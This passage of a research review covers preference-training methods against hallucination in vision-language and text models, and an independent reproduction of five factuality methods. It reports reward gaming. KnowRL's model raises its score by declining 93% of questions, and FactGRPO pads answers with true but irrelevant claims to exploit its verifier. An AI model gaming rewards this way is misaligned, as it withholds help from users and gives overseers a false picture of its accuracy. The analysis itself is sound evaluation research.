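The first term is ordinary DPO. The second trains the model to assign the correct answer a higher probability when it is given the whole image. The last counters likelihood displacement by directly rewarding a higher probability for the correct answer.

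Yang and colleagues trained on 4,800 examples and tested the two training stages separately:

| Training | 7B: AMBER errors | 7B: AMBER coverage | 7B: Object HalBench errors | 13B: AMBER errors | 13B: Object HalBench errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% | 31.8% | 51.0% |
| SFT only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 28.0% | 21.4% | 31.3% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 23.0% | 27.5% | 32.7% |
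| SFT, then DPO | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% | 12.8% | 16.3% |

The "errors" columns again show the share of descriptions with at least one error. Without the alignment step, the 7B model's share on AMBER was almost twice as high, at 22.6% instead of 11.6%. The step helps, but it is less clear why. On AMBER, the 7B model improved by 11.5 points with SFT alone, 12.1 with DPO alone and 23.1 with both. The combined gain is about the sum of the separate gains, as it might be if SFT reduced errors independently, without making DPO more effective. The 13B results fit Yang and colleagues' explanation better, because the combined gain of 19.0 points exceeds the sum of the separate gains, 14.7.

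DPO alone also helped more than their theory suggests. It reduced the share of AMBER descriptions with an error by a third for the 7B model, even though it barely changed the average log-probability of the corrected text on 200 heavily corrected answers.

OPA-DPO's lead over RLAIF-V comes only partly from how it builds pairs. Its 4,800 examples come from the RLAIF-V dataset, and its reference answers are that dataset's preferred responses, so it benefits from RLAIF-V's rankings as well as GPT-4V's corrections. Without the two added terms in the loss, the 7B model had an error in 16.2% of AMBER descriptions and a coverage of 50.4%, the same as RLAIF-V. It used less than a third as many examples, but 15.1% of its descriptions got stuck repeating a sentence or phrase, compared with 0.6% with the full loss.

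The full method also made the model more cautious. Coverage fell by 3.7 points, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the model can omit ambiguous details.

### Errors that a model makes when misled

Sampling and injection are not the only ways to get a bad response. Fu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization*, put the model in situations where it is likely to go wrong and used its output as the rejected response:

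- **Distraction.** The model sees only the 500 parts of the image to which it pays the least attention.
- **Long continuation.** Software removes the last two sentences of a long, accurate description, and the model continues from there. A short phrase encourages it to add detail, and the process repeats three times.
- **Conflict.** GPT-4o-mini writes false statements about the image, which go before the question. DPO then trains the model to answer correctly despite them.

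The chosen responses were existing high-quality descriptions, many of them from a dataset labelled by GPT-4V. Training on about 22,000 pairs reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER descriptions containing an error from 35.1% to 15.8%, while coverage fell only from 51.8% to 50.2%. This is close to RLAIF-V's result, although the chosen text came from outside the model and there was no separate alignment step. DPO can therefore reduce errors even when the chosen text is off-policy.

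The kind of error mattered. On CHAIR, 51.4% of descriptions contained an error before training, and 51.2% did after training on the conflict pairs alone. The share fell to 28.4% with the long-continuation pairs added and to 16.6% with all three kinds. Each addition also increased the amount of data, but the first result suggests that learning to resist false statements in the prompt does little to reduce errors in ordinary descriptions. Fu and colleagues did not verify the rejected responses, so some continuations may have been accurate.

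*When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in the other direction. Its benchmark includes questions with false premises, such as what logo is on a batter's cap when he isn't wearing a cap. After OPA-DPO, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions with an error on CHAIR fell from 53.0% to 10.2%, but the rate at which the model rejected false premises rose only from 5.9% to 15.9%.

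Their own method, HalluVL-DPO, raised the first figure to 83.5% and lowered the second to 12.0%. It uses 20,000 examples from several sources. For some pairs, a true or false hint in the prompt leads the model to write a better or worse answer. For others, the researchers replace one sentence of the model's description with a statement that an absent object is visible, and the model writes the rest. In another set, GPT-5 mini changes an attribute in a correct answer, such as changing blue and white lights to red and yellow.

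Those changed attributes are injected errors. Khayatan and colleagues removed one type of pair at a time while keeping the total at 20,000. Most removals mainly affected tests with similar questions, but removing the attribute pairs lowered performance on every benchmark. The attribute pairs were also more broadly useful than pairs that asked the same questions but used hints to produce the wrong answers. This difference may not be due to who wrote the errors, because one set changed attributes while the other concerned whether an object was present.

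The sources also differed in length. These are the average numbers of tokens in pairs of descriptions by another model, Qwen2-VL-7B:

| Source of the difference | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Hint for one response only | 95 | 185 |
| Opposite hints for both responses | 106 | 103 |
| False sentence inserted, then continued | 173 | 172 |

Training only on the descriptions with one hint shortened the model's captions by more than 70%. The other two sources also reduced errors but kept the captions closer to their original length. Using a model's own text therefore does not prevent the brevity problem found in biographies, whereas inserting a false sentence avoided it almost completely.

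### Pairs that one model makes for another

To test whether a model has to learn from its own errors, Khayatan and colleagues exchanged preference pairs between LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. A model's own pairs tended to work best, but the other model's pairs still helped. Qwen2-VL rejected false premises 58% of the time before training, about 72% after training on LLaVA's pairs and at least 80% after training on its own. LLaVA improved more strongly with Qwen2-VL's pairs, but became worse at recognising objects.

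The newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned only from Qwen2-VL's pairs. Its best version rejected 75.3% of false premises, up from 64.4%, and the share of its CHAIR descriptions with an error fell from 28.6% to 24.9%.

Yu and colleagues found similar transfer with ranked samples. They trained four other models on pairs from OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter model. All four made fewer errors, and some improved more than OmniLMM itself did. Across the eight categories of questions, OmniLMM's scores correlated at 0.81 with those of LLaVA-1.5, one of the four. Perhaps the rejected text need not come from the model being trained, as long as that model makes similar errors. Eight categories are too few to establish this, and the chosen responses also differ in the comparison with RLHF-V's pairs.

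### What carries over to biographies

A vision-language model has the image as evidence when it answers, so training can teach it to use the image more, which also helps with new images. Zhou and colleagues showed examples in which the tuned model paid more attention to the image and less to the surrounding text. A text-only model writing about the invented botanist Elena Marsh, however, has only its memory, and the facts it learns about her do not help it write about other people.

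Using chosen text from outside the model is also less risky for image description than for biographies. A good caption describes things the model can usually see, even if it would have worded them differently, but a biography written from retrieved passages can contain facts the model has never learned. This difference may be why GPT-4V's captions worked well for Fu and colleagues, while retrieval-written biographies did so much harm in FLAME's pilot study. Summarization is more like image description than biography writing is, because the model is given the source text.

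Injected errors may also be more realistic for images than for biographies. Many errors in image descriptions involve objects that often appear together, such as forks and knives or fishing poles and boats. GPT-4V can predict these errors without seeing the model's output, and the same error can occur in thousands of images. It is much harder to predict that a particular model will give York as Marsh's birthplace. Using the model's own errors could therefore help more in biographies, although none of these experiments measured this.

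The lessons about building pairs depend less on the image. Claim-by-claim checking, matched lengths and a consistent style address problems that also occur in biographies. OPA-DPO's alignment step needs more care, because fine-tuning on corrected biographies could train a model to state facts it had not already learned. Long continuation would be easy to adapt. A builder could cut off an accurate biography of Marsh near the end and let the model finish it. Each added claim would need checking against outside evidence, since the model might have reproduced a true fact from its training data.

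## Do the reported gains survive independent testing?

Most of the results so far come from the people who designed the methods. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five factuality methods. None of the five reproduced in full, and when all of them started from the same model, none made long answers substantially more factual. These are the five:

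- **FLAME** adds fact-checked pairs to the general training of an assistant.
- **FactAlign** learns from answers and sentences that a fact-checker has labelled good or bad, without pairing them.
- **FactGRPO** is the online method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, with its reward for precision, detail and relevance.
- **KnowRL** applies reinforcement learning to short questions and rewards the model for declining to answer as well as for being right.
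- **FAITH** estimates whether the model knows the answer, writes that estimate into the prompt, and then applies reinforcement learning.

Only FLAME uses sampled-and-verified pairs, and none of the five uses injected errors. The study is therefore more informative about measuring factuality than about choosing between sources of pairs.

### FLAME in its original setup

Amatya and colleagues retrained all four main versions of Llama-2 70B from the FLAME paper. Lin and colleagues had not released their reward models, so the reproduction used substitutes. It also used a newer GPT-4 model to judge helpfulness. The win rate compares each version with the standard model in the second row.

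| Training | Biography precision: published / reproduced | Win rate: published / reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 44.7% / 53.9% | 27.1% / 26.1% |
| Standard SFT, then DPO for helpfulness | 42.3% / 51.6% | 50.0% / 50.0% |
| Factuality-aware SFT | 49.5% / 54.6% | 29.1% / 19.3% |
| FLAME | 47.9% / 54.2% | 51.2% / 37.7% |

Amatya and colleagues count FLAME's factuality claim as reproduced. All four versions they tested, including FLAME, had higher precision than published, so the comparison between versions matters more. FLAME's lead over the standard model shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6, and its lead over standard SFT from 3.2 to 0.3. On FAVA, another set of fact-seeking questions, FLAME went from a published lead of 6 points over the standard model to trailing it by 0.6. Amatya and colleagues did not test factuality-aware SFT with helpfulness pairs alone, so it is unclear how much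 of the 2.6 points came from the fact-checked pairs.

Independent testing did not reproduce the reported finding that factuality training preserves helpfulness. Correcting for answer length raised the win rate only to 38.6%. The substitute reward models and the newer judge may explain part of the difference from the original result.

### FactAlign in its original setup

*FactAlign* applies Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, at two levels. It labels whole answers by their F1@100, as described earlier, and a sentence counts as good only if every claim in it has support. The loss adds the two levels together:

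$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fKTO}},$$

where fKTO is the sentence-level version and $\lambda=2$. Training runs for three rounds, each with fresh samples, and also includes general preference data.

The largest published gain was for Gemma-2B, a small Google model, whose F1@100 rose from 61.7 to 86.5. Most of that gain came from longer answers. The number of claims per answer doubled from 67 to 135, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. When Amatya and colleagues retrained Gemma-2B without the general preference data, F1@100 fell from 42.8 to 40.1. In the original paper, training without that data also failed, with a score of 61.3 and repetitive answers. The gain therefore depends on the general data as well as the factuality labels.

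The released Llama-3-8B version did better. On 190 prompts, its precision was 73.0%, compared with 67.5% for the model it started from, a gain close to the published 6.6 points. F1@100 rose by 2.7 points, compared with 7.3 in the paper. Supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 per answer, and unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0. This is the study's best evidence that a fact-checker's labels can reduce errors without shortening answers. Chen and colleagues had also found a gain for this model in their comparison with ACPO, though it was smaller.

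### The three reinforcement learning methods

KnowRL's released model shows how a score can improve while a model gets fewer questions right. Its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, slightly more than published. But this measure leaves out questions the model declines. The model declined 93% of them, up from 10%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500. The reward encourages this. A correct answer earns 2, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 1, so an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of

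$$2p-(1-p)=3p-1,$$

which is less than 1 whenever $p$ is below two thirds.

FactGRPO gained 1.1 points on biographies instead of the reported 21.2, but Amatya and colleagues trained it for only 400 steps, about a ninth of the published number. FAITH learned from the short answers in quiz datasets, and its average biography shrank from 274 words to 3.

### Five methods on one base model

In the second part of the study, all five methods started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and were tested on the same biography and Alpaca Fact prompts. VeriScore checked the claims in the responses against web search results. A language model then judged whether each claim was relevant to the question. The table shows precision with and without this relevance filter.

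| Method | Claims / supported claims per biography | Biographies: precision | With relevance filter | Alpaca Fact: precision | With relevance filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 / 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 23.5 / 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 / 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 / 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
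| FactGRPO | 25.4 / 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 / 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

FLAME's precision on biographies was 1.3 points below the untrained model's, but the difference was not statistically significant. The only two significant improvements were in FAITH's filtered precision, which comes from answers of a few words, and in FactGRPO's filtered F1@20, which rose by 0.017. Since the test could detect a change that small, it would probably have detected a gain near FLAME's published 5.6 points.

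Amatya and colleagues also scored FLAME after its SFT stage, which gives a rough estimate of what the factuality pairs added. SFT lowered precision to 33.4% on biographies and 59.4% on Alpaca Fact, and DPO then raised it by 0.4 and 2.7 points. Both increases are smaller than the published gains from the factuality pairs. Neither is significant, and both include the effect of the helpfulness pairs used in the same DPO stage.

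### True claims that do not answer the question

VeriScore credits any claim the web supports, even one irrelevant to the question. When prompted for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the FactGRPO model generated a disclaimer that it had no information about him, along with general claims about garden designers, such as that they consider climate and soil type. These claims are true, so the answer scored 0.93 on the precision term of the reward. The relevance term can add at most 0.1, too little to outweigh the reward for such padding.

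*Core* (2024) had already suggested that a model could raise its factual precision by stating obvious facts or repeating likely ones. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports that FactGRPO's designers saw this problem in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model called him an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. VeriScore also counts near-duplicates, such as "was a community leader" and "was an activist", as separate successes.

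For every method except FAITH, between 36% and 46% of biographies contained at least one supported but irrelevant claim. The relevance filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca Fact. Amatya and colleagues describe FactGRPO as exploiting its reward by adding such claims. Its reward does rise with the number of irrelevant claims, but after this short training run they were no more common than in the other methods. Only 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained any, the bottom of the range.

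The same weakness can affect preference pairs. Suppose one sample about the invented botanist Elena Marsh makes four true claims about her and one false one, while another makes five true claims about mosses. A checker that searches the whole web would score the second higher. FActScore partly avoids this problem because it checks claims only against the person's Wikipedia article, which is unlikely to support general facts about mosses.

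### How reliable are claim-based scores?

That protection has a drawback. Precision fell by about twenty points when Amatya and colleagues used Wikipedia articles instead of web results as evidence, and the order of the methods changed. FLAME and FactGRPO moved from slightly below the untrained model to above it, although only FactGRPO's lead was significant.

The choice of $K$ can also decide whether a method seems to work. The untrained model's F1@K on one set of biographies was 0.44 at $K=5$ and 0.33 at $K=29$. Amatya and colleagues set $K$ to 20 for biographies, the median number of claims in those written by an earlier group of models. Adding one more FactGRPO run raised the median to 23, and at $K=23$ FactGRPO's gain was no longer significant. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* avoids $K$, which it calls a "semi-arbitrary constant", by reporting the number of supported claims. *Beyond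 Precision* proposes measuring recall against a list of facts extracted from documents about the question, so the score depends on the choice of documents instead of $K$.

Claim extraction also adds noise. When VeriScore processed the same responses twice, it extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them. Evaluating a single model twice on 64 prompts changed its F1@100 by 1.5 points. For this reason, Amatya and colleagues compared FactAlign with its base model in one session on the same prompts. A published gain of a point or two could be noise if the models were scored in separate runs.

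The 300 hand-labelled claims came in equal numbers from the five methods and the untrained model. The two researchers who labelled them did not see the automatic verdicts, and they agreed that 24 were not claims at all. They agreed with each other 78% of the time. VeriScore matched their shared verdict 84% of the time, but that figure covers only claims on which they agreed, which were presumably easier. Most of VeriScore's mistakes were rejections of claims that the evidence supported, so true precision may be higher than the scores suggest. The relevance filter was also too strict. It was correct for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the drops in precision overstate the amount of padding.

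Claim checkers do much worse on specialised material. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested them on sentences from AI-written research reports, about a fifth of which contained deliberately inserted errors. SAFE was right 55.9% of the time and VeriScore 52.5%. VeriScore recognised only 37% of the supported sentences, because such checkers tend to label a sentence "unsupported" when a search finds nothing useful.

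People were not a reliable alternative, since specialists with PhD-level training judged only 60.8% of hidden test sentences correctly on their own. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after they reviewed verdicts and evidence from three successively stronger AI checkers. A checker that Huang and colleagues built to read whole documents reached 83.4%, but cost \$1.16 per sentence. At \$1.16 per claim, labelling the roughly 60,000 claims in FactTune's training biographies would cost about \$70,000.

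### Reasons the shared test may understate the gains

Amatya and colleagues trained only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the frozen model, and used smaller training budgets than the original papers. They trained each method once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already gone through extensive preference training, so it may have less room to improve than a pre-trained model.

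The shared test also put FLAME at a disadvantage by reusing answers from Llama-2 70B in the SFT stage, which is meant to use the model's own answers to fact-seeking prompts. The reused answers are close to the outside text FLAME was designed to avoid, and they may be why precision fell during SFT. The trained model also scored slightly lower than the untrained one on FLAME's own reward for factual precision, 1.04 against 1.13 per thousand words. If training did not raise the reward, the result can't show whether a model that had learned from the pairs would make fewer errors.

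Only one of the five research groups, FAITH's, had replied to questions about differences between the papers and the released files. It supplied missing training data and confirmed that one configuration file was lost.

### What other reruns add for each source of pairs

Two other experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct found much larger gains from sampled and fact-checked pairs than the shared test did. Gu and colleagues' rerun of FactTune raised precision on biographies by 7.7 points, and in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, SFT and DPO together raised precision from 25.9% to 46.6%. The second experiment is less independent because the paper shares three authors with FLAME, and both experiments used similar checkers for training and grading. Still, the results make it unlikely that fact-checked pairs have no effect on this model. The loss of helpfulness seems harder to dismiss, because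 the DPO model in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* won only 37.8% of comparisons with the original model, almost the same as FLAME's reproduced win rate.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether the samples have to come from the model being trained. All the runs in this table use Mask-DPO, and the scores are for questions similar to the training questions.

| Source of the responses | Graded by ANAH-v2 | Graded by FActScore |
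|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| Both from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.5% | 25.6% |
| Both from another model, InternLM2-7B | 59.4% | 21.3% |
| Both from Llama, chosen one written with a reference document | 39.4% | 16.2% |

Training on another model's samples produced only about a third of the gain from training on the model's own, whichever checker graded the answers. This supports using the model's own text, but the chosen and rejected responses were changed together, so the result does not show whose errors DPO should penalise.

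The last row confirms FLAME's pilot study, in which preferring text written with retrieved passages made biographies less accurate. Here too, the model made more correct claims (8.0 per answer instead of 6.0) but many more incorrect ones (33.1 instead of 21.3). Errors in the chosen text are a less likely cause than in the pilot study, because Mask-DPO does not reward sentences marked as wrong. Unfamiliar facts or a different style could still explain the lower accuracy. This result is a reason for caution about outside text in general, including fully rewritten corrections. Neither this experiment nor the October 2026 study tested minimal corrections of a model's own errors.

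The October 2026 study did not test confidence-ranked pairs either. Zhang, Peng and colleagues came closest to an independent check with a smaller rerun of FactTune-MC, which reproduced little of the original gain.

Injected-error pairs seem to have had no independent test. Chaduvula and colleagues repeated their own comparison on Llama-3.2-1B with three random seeds. The hallucination rate was 29.2% with F-DPO and 41.3% with standard DPO, and it varied by less than a point between seeds. Random variation between training runs therefore does not explain the difference, but the use of GPT-4o-mini for both labels and scores remains a problem.
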